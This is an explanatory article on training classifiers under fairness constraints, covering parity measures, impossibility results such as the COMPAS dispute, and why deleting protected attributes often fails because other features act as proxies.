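# Training Classifiers Under Fairness Constraints: From Removing Protected Attributes to Optimising for Parity

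## What does it mean for a classifier to discriminate?

A classifier is a rule, learned from labelled examples, that assigns each person to a class, such as "approve" or "reject" for a loan applicant, or "high risk" or "low risk" for a defendant. The examples often come from past decisions. If the people who made those decisions treated women or an ethnic minority worse than others, a classifier trained on the records will tend to do the same. Computer scientists have two main ways of preventing this during training. One is to withhold protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race, sex or age on which the law restricts discrimination. The other is to change what the training algorithm optimises, so that it penalises measured differences between groups as well as errors.

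Deciding whether a classifier discriminates requires a definition of discrimination, and there is no agreed one. De Bodt, Mulders and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in machine learning*, list nineteen criteria. Far fewer are used regularly. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, reviewed 33 methods and found only five measures of group fairness that appear in two or more of them. Some of the leading measures are mathematically incompatible with one another.

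### Labels, losses and thresholds

A classifier is trained on a table with one row for each person. Most columns hold features, which are facts available at the time of the decision, such as income, schooling and years in the last job. One column holds the label, which records what happened, such as whether a borrower repaid, or what somebody decided, such as whether a firm hired an applicant. One of the two possible labels, usually the desirable one, is called positive.

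A training algorithm searches for a formula that turns the features into a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the chance that the label is positive. It typically starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the labels. A count of errors would make a poor loss because a small change in a weight usually leaves the count unchanged, which gives no indication of how to adjust the weight. Algorithms therefore usually use a smooth loss instead. Under the logistic loss, for example, a score of 0.9 for someone with a positive label adds about 0.11 to the total, while a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3.

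A threshold turns the score into a decision. A threshold of one half minimises errors if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but in practice they rarely are. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) imagine a lender that loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. This lender breaks even when an applicant's chance of repaying is 6/7, or about 86%.

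The loss measures how closely a classifier's predictions match the records, even if the records reflect discrimination. If employers turned down capable women, a formula that also turns them down will have a lower loss than one that does not. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes an employment bureau that trains a matching model on its own files, in which companies have systematically favoured white men for senior posts. It also describes a harder case, in which the labels are accurate. A bank cannot observe whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage after a job loss. If such help varies with ethnicity, then ethnicity improves the estimate of risk, and a bank that uses it will earn more. Kamiran and Calders still regard the practice as legally and ethically unacceptable.

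An engineer can intervene before, during or after training. Before training, one can edit the data by deleting columns, changing some labels or giving some rows more weight. Surveys such as that of de Bodt and colleagues place the deletion of a protected attribute at this stage, though its purpose is to limit what training can learn. During training, one can add a penalty to the loss that grows with the gap between groups, or impose a constraint that limits the gap in the trained classifier. After training, one can alter the model's decisions without changing the model, usually by setting a different threshold for each group. This is called post-processing. Barocas and colleagues think that intervening during training can preserve the most accuracy, because the algorithm takes the fairness criterion into account as it optimises. But this approach requires access to the raw data and the training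 code, and a given technique often suits only certain kinds of model. Post-processing works on any model, but it openly applies different standards to different groups.

### How the problem was posed

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers in educational testing debated when a college admissions test was unfair to black students. Barocas and colleagues trace several of today's fairness criteria to that literature.

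*Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) is the founding paper on discrimination in data mining. It studies classification rules, which are if-then statements that an algorithm extracts from a database, and defines when such a rule discriminates. An extended version, *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010), gives the example of a rule that assigns people who live in New York to the "bad credit" class and holds 25% of the time. When the rule is narrowed to black people who live in New York, it holds 75% of the time. The ratio of the two, here three, measures how much more often the rule holds once the protected attribute is added, and the analyst decides what ratio is too high. The 2008 paper also reports that deleting the discriminatory attributes is not enough to prevent discrimination, because other information can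 stand in for them.

Pedreschi and colleagues mainly looked for discrimination in records and rules, while a Dutch group around Calders, Kamiran and Verwer wanted to train classifiers that would not repeat it. *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009) defined the task as finding an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute. *Classifying without discriminating* (Kamiran and Calders, 2009) proposed "massaging" the training data by changing as few labels as possible to remove the gap between groups, then training as usual. *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (Calders and Verwer, 2010) modified the classifier itself. It tested three changes to naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic model: shifting the probability of a positive decision, training one model per group and balancing them, and treating the unbiased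 label as a hidden quantity for the algorithm to estimate.

Kamiran and Calders explain the group's measure of discrimination using a table of ten job applicants, five men and five women. The applicants' results, by the job they applied for, were as follows.

| Job | Men accepted | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Healthcare | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Education | no applicants | 0 of 3 |
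| All jobs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The measure is the acceptance rate of the favoured group minus that of the other group, which here is 4/5 − 2/5 = 2/5, or 40 percentage points. It can be calculated for both the labels in the training data and the decisions of a trained classifier, so one can check whether the gap is smaller in the decisions than in the labels. Kamiran and Calders preferred a difference to a significance test because a test indicates whether there is a gap but not how severe it is. A test on ten people would not find much anyway, because a split at least this favourable to the men would occur about a quarter of the time even if sex had played no part.

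The table also shows how much a raw gap can leave out. Within each type of job the women did at least as well as the men, and the whole 40-point gap comes from three women who applied for education jobs that nobody got. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, argued that earlier techniques, which tried to remove the entire gap, ignored the part that other attributes such as education level may explain. But job type may not excuse the employer. If recruiters steered the women towards education, a comparison within job types would hide that discrimination. Barocas and colleagues warn against holding constant the mechanism through which a decision maker discriminates, and we cannot tell from the counts alone whether job type is such a mechanism here.

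### Four measures on one example

A slightly larger example helps distinguish the measures. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 60 are qualified in A and 30 in B. A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive label (here, qualified), so the base rates are 60% for A and 30% for B. A classifier accepts 54 of the 60 qualified applicants in A and 8 of the 40 unqualified ones. In B, it accepts 21 of the 30 qualified applicants and 7 of the 70 unqualified ones.

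| Rate | A | B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate: accepted, out of everyone | 62% | 28% | 34 |
| True positive rate: accepted, out of the qualified | 90% | 70% | 20 |
| False positive rate: accepted, out of the unqualified | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| Precision: qualified, out of the accepted | 87% | 75% | 12 |
| Accuracy: correct decisions, out of everyone | 86% | 84% | 2 |

Judged by accuracy alone, the classifier serves both groups about equally well. Each parity measure below requires one or two of the other rates to be equal across the two groups. The parity gap is the difference that remains between the groups in those rates.

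**Demographic parity** requires equal acceptance rates. With Ŷ for the decision and G for the group, the condition is

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).

Demographic parity requires Kamiran and Calders's measure to be zero, and it doesn't use the label. The example misses it by 34 points. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections. First, a firm could satisfy the condition by selecting carefully in A and then picking 62 members of B by lot. Second, a flawless classifier would fail it, because it would accept the 60 qualified people in A but only the 30 in B. Any classifier that satisfies demographic parity here must make at least 30 mistakes in 200 decisions, which suggests that parity can reduce accuracy.

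Both objections assume that the label can be trusted. If "qualified" means "a past manager chose to hire this person", a perfect classifier just reproduces the manager's decisions, and it becomes an advantage that demographic parity ignores the label. This is the case for the employment bureau above. Barocas and colleagues mention another argument for demographic parity, that all groups have an equal claim to what is on offer. They also note that it is popular partly because it is often the easiest criterion to handle mathematically.

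**Equal opportunity**, a term that Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B),

where Y is the label. People who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. In the example a qualified member of A is accepted nine times in ten and a qualified member of B seven times in ten, a gap of 20 points.

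**Equalized odds** also requires equal false positive rates, so people with a negative label must be accepted at the same rate in each group. The example fails this condition too, by 10 percentage points and again in A's favour, because an unqualified member of A is twice as likely to be accepted. A perfect classifier satisfies both of Hardt and colleagues' conditions whatever the base rates, which they consider a main advantage over demographic parity.

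The case for equalising error rates is based on who is harmed by mistakes. Barocas and colleagues point out that higher error rates may fall on groups that are already worse off, and that publishing error rates gives the decision maker a reason to collect better data. But when base rates differ, even the best possible predictor will generally have different error rates in the two groups. Forcing them to be equal can then mean performing worse than necessary in one group without benefiting anyone in the other. Error rates also depend on the labels, so treating the "qualified" equally is worth little if the label was unjust.

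**Calibration** concerns the score. It holds when a given score means the same chance of a positive label in each group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) for every score s.

A stricter version also requires that chance to equal s, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are qualified. Suppose a model gives every applicant either 0.7 or 0.2. In A, 80 people score 0.7, of whom 56 are qualified, and 20 score 0.2, of whom 4 are. In B, 20 people score 0.7, of whom 14 are qualified, and 80 score 0.2, of whom 16 are. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet a single threshold of 0.5 accepts 80% of A and 20% of B, with true positive rates of 93% and 47%.

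Ordinary training often produces approximate calibration, at least where the features reveal group membership. Barocas and colleagues therefore doubt that requiring calibration would change current practice much. Methods that alter the training objective mostly address the other three measures.

For a yes-or-no decision, the nearest equivalent of calibration is equal precision, also called predictive parity, which requires that the same share of accepted people be qualified in each group. The original example does not meet this requirement, since 87% of those accepted in A are qualified, compared with 75% in B.

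### Why the measures conflict

The best-known dispute over these definitions concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. These are false positives, and they harm the defendant because the positive class here is the undesirable one. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both sides' figures were correct. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a rating that is equally reliable for both will generally have different error rates for each.

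Her argument rests on an identity. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The classifier accepts TPR × p × N of the qualified and FPR × (1 − p) × N of the unqualified, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Precision, or PPV, fixes the ratio between these two numbers: for every qualified person accepted there are (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified ones. Rearranging gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

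In group A this works out as 1.5 × 8/54 × 0.9 = 20%, and in group B as 3/7 × 7/21 × 0.7 = 10%, as in the table. Now suppose an engineer gives both groups a precision of 75% and a true positive rate of 90%. The last two factors are then the same for both groups, but p/(1 − p) is still 1.5 in A and 0.43 in B, so the false positive rates have to be 45% in A and 13% in B. No adjustment to the classifier can close this gap at that precision and true positive rate, because p/(1 − p) is a property of the population.

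A classifier can avoid the conflict between equal precision and equal error rates only by accepting no unqualified people. If it accepts half of the qualified people in each group and nobody else, both groups have a precision of 100%, a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of zero, even though the classifier is far from perfect. In practice nearly every classifier, including COMPAS, accepts some unqualified people along with the qualified ones. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, out of 6,150 defendants in total, so equal precision made unequal error rates unavoidable.

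Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. They consider three conditions: calibration in the strict sense within each group, the same average score in both groups for people with a positive label, and the same for people with a negative label. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

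The example shows why, because strict calibration implies that the scores in each group add up to its number of qualified people. Let y be the average score of qualified people and x that of unqualified people, both the same in groups A and B. Then 60y + 40x = 60 in group A and 30y + 70x = 30 in group B. The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so it limits a judge who estimates risks by hand as much as it limits an algorithm.

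Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds in much the same way. Let t be the common true positive rate and f the common false positive rate. Equal acceptance requires 60t + 40f = 30t + 70f, which gives t = f. Qualified and unqualified applicants would then have the same chance of acceptance, as they would under random selection.

These results are easy to overstate. *Maximal Fairness* (Defrance and De Bie, 2023) examined seven common measures and found every pair compatible over a non-trivial range of base rates. It identified twelve combinations to which no further measure can be added, seven with two measures and five with three. Compatible measures can still have unattractive results. To combine demographic parity with equal opportunity in the example while leaving A's decisions as they are, the classifier would have to accept 27 of B's 30 qualified applicants and 35 of the 70 unqualified.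 Other researchers look for a compromise where the criteria cannot all hold. *Beyond incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2025), for example, offers an algorithm for trading one criterion off against another. Somebody still has to decide which gap matters most, and that depends on how the decision affects people and how reliable the labels are.

### Two terms from American law

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification.

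Technical papers use the term "disparate impact" loosely. Chouldechova applies it to any penalty policy with an unintended and disproportionate adverse effect on a group, while Waller and colleagues list it as a ratio of acceptance rates. In the example of groups A and B, that ratio is 28 to 62, or 0.45. The ratio would not settle a legal case, since the employer could still try to justify the criteria that produced it.

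## Why does removing the protected attribute often fail?

The simplest way to stop a classifier from using race or sex is to delete the column that records it. Computer scientists call a classifier "aware" if it receives the protected attribute when it makes a decision and "unaware" if it does not. Gillis and Spiess (2019), in *Big Data and Discrimination*, cite a federal regulation that forbids American lenders to consider race, religion and certain other characteristics when evaluating an applicant. If a loan officer meets the applicant in person, nobody can rule out that race influenced the decision, but with a model, one can at least check that race is not among the inputs.

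A classifier trained without the protected attribute can still produce large gaps between groups. The remaining features may reveal each person's group, omitting the attribute may cause training to give those features the wrong weight, and the labels may themselves be biased.

### An example with two postcodes

Suppose a bank approved 60% of past applicants from group A and 30% from group B, and that within each group the approval rate was the same in every postcode. The groups are equal in size. In group A, 80% of people live in postcode 1 and 20% in postcode 2, and in group B these shares are reversed. The bank trains a classifier on records that contain only the group, the postcode and the decision.

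If the classifier receives group as an input, it gives everyone in A a score of 0.6 and everyone in B a score of 0.3, whatever their postcode. With a threshold of 0.5, it approves all of A and none of B.

Now the bank deletes the group column. Four in five residents of postcode 1 belong to A, so the past approval rate there is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. In postcode 2 it is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36. These rates become the scores, so with the same threshold the bank approves everyone in postcode 1 and nobody in postcode 2.

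| | A approved | B approved | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past decisions | 60% | 30% | 30 |
| Aware classifier | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Unaware classifier | 80% | 20% | 60 |

Deleting the column narrows the classifier's gap from 100 points to 60, still twice the gap in the bank's records. The postcode had no influence on past decisions. It helps to predict them only because it carries information about the group, which makes it a proxy.

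Much of the gap comes from the threshold, which turns a modest difference in score into the difference between certain approval and certain refusal. The average score is 0.504 in A and 0.396 in B, so if the bank approved each applicant with a probability equal to the score, the gap would be only about 11 percentage points. The gap would be zero at a threshold of 0.3, where the unaware classifier approves everyone, and at 0.6, where it approves nobody.

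Real data rarely contain one feature as revealing as this postcode, but several weaker ones combined can reveal as much. Reid and O'Callaghan, in *Ignorance isn't bliss*, note that an applicant's degree subject, past employers, part-time work and extracurricular activities can together strongly indicate their sex. Gillis and Spiess expect this to happen almost everywhere once a model combines many variables in complex ways.

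### How omission changes the other weights

Statisticians knew about a related problem long before anyone worried about fair classifiers. Suppose an outcome y, such as a wage, follows the formula

y = βx + γa,

plus a constant and some random error. Here x is a permitted feature, and a is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient β measures what x contributes among people of the same group, and γ measures the difference between groups among people with the same x. If an analyst leaves out a, ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting such a formula, sets the coefficient on x to the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. Substituting the true formula for y gives

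Cov(x, βx + γa) / Var(x) = β + γ × Cov(x, a) / Var(x) = β + γδ,

where δ is the slope of a on x, or how fast the share of group members changes as x rises. The extra term γδ is called omitted-variable bias.

*Omitted variable bias* (2015) applies the formula to wages that depend on years of education and, because of prejudice, on race. Suppose that a year of education adds 1 euro to a worker's hourly wage, that being black lowers it by 3 euros (γ = −3), and that the share of black workers falls by 5 percentage points with each extra year of education (δ = −0.05). A regression without race then values a year of education at 1 + 0.15 = 1.15 euros an hour. It attributes part of the racial penalty to lack of education, and so lowers its wage predictions for everyone with little education, many of whom are black. Collecting more data does not remove the bias, which disappears only if race has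 no effect on wages or no relation to education.

The same formula reproduces the postcode example. Let x be 1 in postcode 1 and 0 in postcode 2, and let a be 1 for group A. Postcode had no effect of its own, so β = 0. The difference between groups is γ = 0.3. Group A makes up 80% of residents in postcode 1 and 20% in postcode 2, so δ = 0.6. The coefficient on postcode is therefore 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, which is the difference between the scores of 0.54 and 0.36.

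Removing the attribute changes the gap between the groups' average predictions from βΔ + γ to (β + γδ)Δ, where Δ is the difference between the groups in average x. Since δΔ equals the squared correlation between x and a, usually written R², the new gap is βΔ + γR². With several features, R² is the share of the variation in group membership that they jointly explain in a linear regression. In the postcode example, R² is 0.36, so the gap is 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.108, the 11 points found above.

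Removing the attribute therefore eliminates γ only to the extent that the other features fail to predict group membership. If they predict it perfectly, removing the attribute changes nothing. The other part of the gap, βΔ, remains in either case because it comes from features that also predict the outcome within each group. This qualifies the conclusion in *Omitted variable bias* that removing the attribute is likely to amplify discrimination. In the wage example, the average gap after removing race is smaller than in the model that includes race, but larger than it would be if the model ignored race and weighted education correctly.

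Removing the attribute can also widen the gap when γ and βΔ have opposite signs. Reid and O'Callaghan generated artificial hiring data in which suitable women tended to have less experience than suitable men. A model with access to both experience and sex gave a negative weight to being male, which compensated for men's longer experience. Women were 34% of the applicants and 27% of those the model selected. Retraining the model without the sex variable lowered women's share of those selected to 17% and accuracy from 77% to 74%. The model could no longer distinguish suitable women from less suitable men with the same experience. Removal narrows the gap in other data, but a similar problem may arise with credit scores. Gillis and Spiess point out that minority borrowers may rely more on lenders outside the mainstream, whose loans credit agencies may treat less favourably. A model that includes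 race could give the score less weight for minority borrowers.

These formulas are exact only for linear regression. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi, 2019) extends the idea to classifiers in general. It starts with the most accurate classifier that uses every feature, including the protected attribute, and looks at how that classifier ranks people within each group. If another classifier changes the ranking within a group, the paper treats this as a sign of latent discrimination, in which permitted features stand in for the protected attribute.

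The unaware classifier in the postcode example fails their test. The aware classifier gives all members of A the same score, but the unaware one approves those in postcode 1 and refuses those in postcode 2. In effect it turns down some members of A because most of their neighbours belong to B. The test assumes that the original ranking within each group was fair, which is doubtful if the labels are biased.

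### When the labels are biased

The bank's labels record whom it approved, not who would have repaid. If equal shares of A and B would have repaid, the 30-point gap in the records is entirely due to discrimination. Yet the unaware classifier agrees with 59% of the bank's past decisions, while refusing everyone, which treats the groups identically, agrees with only 55%. Testing the classifier on more of the bank's records would not reveal the problem, because those records contain the same bias.

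*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of how such labels arise. Arrest records overstate crime in poor neighbourhoods that the police patrol more heavily, and medical records omit illnesses that doctors failed to diagnose in patients with worse access to care.

They also measured how much biased labels matter by taking existing data and changing some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in each training set. They then trained ordinary classifiers without the protected attribute and tested them on unaltered data. To measure how well the remaining features reveal the group, they trained a second classifier to predict the protected attribute and calculated its AUC, which is the probability that it correctly ranks two people chosen at random, one from each group. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing,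 and an AUC of 1 means the features separate the groups perfectly.

The table shows the gap in true positive rates, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

| Prediction task (protected attribute) | AUC for predicting the attribute | No labels changed | 20% changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease in chest X-rays (sex) | 0.998 | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| Census income (marital status) | 0.989 | 36 | 43 | 63 |
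| Violent crime in communities (ethnicity) | 0.985 | 33 | 39 | 67 |
| Census income (sex) | 0.935 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Skin conditions (skin type) | 0.895 | 9 | 16 | 28 |
| German credit (age) | 0.794 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| Reoffending, COMPAS data (ethnicity) | 0.694 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment (ethnicity) | 0.682 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Changing the labels produced a very large gap between the groups when the features predicted group membership well. In the last two rows, it made no statistically significant difference, even when every positive label in the disadvantaged group was changed to negative. An unaware classifier can reproduce bias against a group only if its features help identify the group's members. Otherwise, the changed labels lower the scores of similar people in both groups, and the advantaged group's true positive rate did fall in the last two tasks.

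The eight tasks differ in many ways besides proxy strength, so the pattern across rows is not conclusive. But Ceccon and colleagues also varied proxy strength within single tasks. On the census income data (with sex as the attribute) and the employment data, they deleted features one at a time, starting with the one most correlated with the attribute. As the AUC fell, the altered labels had less effect. The figures in the first results column may include some bias, since nobody knows how fair the original labels were.

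### What happens to real data

Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree, which classifies people through a series of yes-or-no questions, on four data sets, once with the protected attribute and once without it. They then compared the gaps in positive decisions on data the tree had not seen.

| Data set | Label | Gap with attribute (points) | Gap without (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Good or bad credit risk | 11.09 | 9.32 |
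| Census income | Income above $50,000 | 16.48 | 16.65 |
| Communities and crimes | High or low violent crime | 40.14 | 38.07 |
| Dutch census 2001 | High- or low-level occupation | 34.91 | 17.92 |

In three of the four data sets, removing the attribute made almost no difference. Kamiran and Calders call this the redlining effect, after the practice of American lenders who refused loans in minority neighbourhoods instead of refusing minority borrowers openly. The effect may arise because other columns reveal the protected attribute. In the census income data, that attribute is sex, but another column records family relationships with values such as "husband" and "wife", so the sex column is redundant for many married people. In the fourth data set, the Dutch census, removing the attribute cut the gap by about half.

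Kamiran and Calders next deleted the feature most correlated with the protected attribute, then the second most correlated, and so on. Each deletion typically lowered both the gap and the accuracy. On the census income data, almost all of the other methods they tried, which relabelled, reweighted or resampled the training examples, offered a better trade-off between a small gap and high accuracy. One classifier, which bases its decision on a person's seven nearest neighbours in the data, had a gap of 17.93 points. Deleting the sex attribute lowered the gap only slightly, while resampling the borderline cases in the training data lowered it to 0.11 points.

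Gillis and Spiess ran a similar test on mortgages. They simulated a population from applications made in the Boston area in 1990, with about fifty variables for each person. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 2,000 simulated clients and used it to estimate the risk of default for 2,000 new ones. The estimates differed between white, black and Hispanic clients. When they removed race, much of the difference remained. When they also removed the ten variables most correlated with race, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

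The original data did not record defaults, so Gillis and Spiess simulated them, assuming that race had no direct effect. In the notation above, γ was zero and the gap came entirely from βΔ, the differences in income, credit history and other characteristics that affected default in the simulation. The experiment shows that deleting race and its closest correlates may not close a gap, but it does not show that the random forest used the remaining variables to infer anyone's race. Gillis and Spiess warn that their figures do not describe the actual mortgage market.

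The best test of a system in commercial use concerns Facebook. Its Lookalike Audiences tool found users who resembled the people on an advertiser's list. In March 2019, to settle a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and others, Facebook agreed to change the tool for housing, credit and job advertisements. The new version, Special Ad Audiences, did not consider users' age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, school or zip code, or whom they were "interested in". According to Facebook, it relied on similarities in online behaviour.

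Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared the old and new tools. They drew lists of 10,000 people from New York voter records, varying the share of men from none to all. They gave each list to both tools and ran the same advertisement, for Google's search engine, to the resulting audiences. When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the advertisement through the old tool and 91.2% through the new one. When it contained only men, men made up over 99% and over 95% respectively. Age followed the same pattern. When everyone on the list was 18 to 24, the average viewer was about 22 with either tool.

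These numbers are harder to interpret because a separate algorithm, Facebook's delivery system, decides which members of an audience see an advertisement. When the old tool was given a list with equal numbers of men and women, about 70% of the people reached were men. Another test showed two job advertisements to a single audience that the researchers expected to be balanced by gender. Women were 72% of those who saw the one for supermarket jobs, and men were 66% of those who saw the one for jobs in artificial intelligence. But the delivery system affects both tools, so it cannot explain why removing the profile fields made so little difference.

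The evidence on race is weaker because Facebook did not report the race of the people who saw an advertisement. Sapiezynski and colleagues instead used North Carolina voter records, which include race, and Facebook's estimates of audience size. From a list of black voters, the new tool built an audience that contained an estimated 62% of the black voters on a separate, much larger list, but only 12% of the white voters on a similar list. The old tool's figures were 61% and 16%. The new tool was, if anything, more skewed in this comparison, but slightly less skewed over twenty repetitions. Most members of these audiences were not in the voter records, so the researchers call the results suggestive.

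Lists made up entirely of women or of black voters are also an extreme test, because no employer would deliberately submit one. But an employer might well ask to reach people who resemble its current staff. Sapiezynski and colleagues tried this with a list of Facebook employees. Men made up 88% of the people who saw the resulting job advertisement, compared with 54% for a list built from random phone numbers.

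Facebook's parent company, Meta, later stopped using the tool for housing advertisements under a June 2022 settlement, as the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* page records. Meta replaced it with a system that addresses disparities in who sees the advertisements. The Justice Department announced that a court would oversee Meta's compliance through June 27, 2026.

### Measuring a proxy

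A developer can check in advance whether removal is likely to work by trying to predict the protected attribute from the other features, as Ceccon and colleagues did. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) uses the balanced error rate for this purpose, the average of the error rates in the two groups. Guessing gives a rate of 50%, compared with 20% in the postcode example.

The paper links this measure to the ratio of acceptance rates. Under its definition, data admit disparate impact if some classifier could use them to accept the disadvantaged group at no more than 80% of the other group's rate. The paper proves that such a classifier exists if and only if one can predict group membership from the data with a balanced error rate of 1/2 − β/8 or less. Here β is the share of the disadvantaged group that the classifier accepts, not a regression coefficient as before.

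One half of the proof starts with a classifier that accepts a share β of group B and at least β/0.8 = 1.25β of group A. Suppose we guess that everyone it accepts is in A and everyone it rejects is in B. This guess is wrong for a share β of B and at most 1 − 1.25β of A, so the average of the two error rates is at most 1/2 − β/8. If the classifier accepts 20% of B, this bound is 47.5%, barely better than the 50% from random guessing. Even features that barely predict the group can therefore support a classifier with a large disparity. But the theorem proves only that such a classifier exists, and the most accurate classifier for the same data may be quite different.

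The result of such a test depends on the method used to predict the attribute. A simple correlation can miss a pattern that a neural network would find, so *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) recommends testing with the same kind of model that will make the decisions. It also concludes that a feature can legally count as a proxy if it reveals membership for only part of a protected group. Testing for these partial proxies is statistically difficult because the number of possible combinations of features, attributes and subgroups grows exponentially, and a search through all of them will turn up some apparent proxies by chance.

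An average measure such as AUC can also hide a proxy that works for only a few people. If a feature is present for 5% of a group's members and for nobody else, its AUC is 0.525, close to guessing, but it identifies those 5% with certainty. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, therefore proposes looking for the value or range of a feature in which the group is most concentrated. The cut-off has to depend on the size of the group. If a feature were flagged only when at least 95% of the people in some range of its values were members, that range would have to be 19 times as common among members as among non-members for a group that makes up half the population, and about 614 times as common for a group that makes up 3%. Applying the 19-times standard to both groups would lower the smaller group's cut-off to 37%. Lenders have no agreed standard of this kind. Research cited by Sharma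 found that they often sort variables into green, yellow and red lists using judgement and ad hoc statistics.

A feature can be a strong proxy for the protected attribute without the model using it. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, distinguishes a feature's capacity to reveal the protected attribute from its use in producing decisions. In both versions of the bank's classifier, the postcode identifies the group correctly four times in five, but only the unaware version uses it. A predictor of the protected attribute would give the same result in both cases because its accuracy depends on the data and not on the bank's classifier.

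A model that uses a strong proxy may produce a large gap between groups for some other reason. Changing one feature, holding the rest fixed and rerunning the model will show whether its decisions depend on that feature, but not why. Education, for example, may differ between groups and also predict repayment within each group, and a model could give it weight for either reason.

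## When does removal help, and how else can proxies be handled?

Removal can work. In the Dutch census data, deleting the protected attribute halved the gap. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, argue that removal deserves more credit than researchers usually give it. Many models fit the same data about equally well, which researchers call model multiplicity. A developer choosing between two equally accurate models has good reason to pick the one with the smaller gap in acceptance rates. In Höltgen and Oliver's experiments, that was usually the "unaware" model, which doesn't use the protected attribute.

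Equally accurate models can treat groups very differently because of borderline cases. Suppose that 10% of applicants have a 48% chance of a positive label. The most accurate classifier refuses them and is right for 52% of them. A classifier that accepts them is right for 48%, which lowers its overall accuracy by a tenth of 4 points, or 0.4 points. But if these applicants all belong to group B, and B is half the population, B's acceptance rate rises by 20 points. Höltgen and Oliver prove that the gap between the groups' acceptance rates can differ between two classifiers by at most the share of people on whom they disagree, divided by the smaller group's share of the population. Here that limit is 0.1/0.5, or 20 points, so B's rate could not have risen further.

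### How logistic regression can widen a gap

Logistic regression, one of the most common methods for data in tables, adds up the weighted features to get a total z and converts it into a score, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If group membership is an input, its weight shifts z by the same amount for every member of the group, but the effect on the score depends on where the person starts. For example, adding 0.75 to z raises a score of 0.90 to 0.95, but a score of 0.50 to 0.68. A weight that reflects an overall difference between groups therefore has its largest effect on scores near one half, where it changes decisions if the threshold is also one half.

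The threshold can widen the gap further. In a calibrated model, each group's average score equals its base rate, but a threshold can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in acceptance rates, as in the postcode example. Höltgen and Oliver prove that the acceptance gap is at least as large as the difference in base rates if the scores are calibrated, every score above the threshold is at least as common in group A as in group B, and every score below it is at least as common in B as in A.

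One study uses census data from New York to illustrate the problem, predicting whether someone earns at least $50,000 based on either education alone or education and sex. The study also used boosted trees, which build many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

| Model | Men predicted to earn $50,000 | Women predicted to earn $50,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
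| Logistic regression with sex | 47.7% | 21.2% | 70.0% |
| Boosted trees with sex | 38.9% | 21.2% | 70.3% |
| Logistic regression without sex | 38.9% | 44.9% | 69.9% |

Logistic regression with sex as an input required an associate's degree of men and a master's degree of women. Without sex, it required a bachelor's degree of everyone, and it accepted a larger share of women than men because more women had higher degrees. The boosted trees show that some of the original 26-point gap arose because logistic regression overestimated men's incomes near the threshold. The trees, which are more flexible and also used sex as an input, accepted 9% fewer of all the men, but still had a gap of nearly 18 points.

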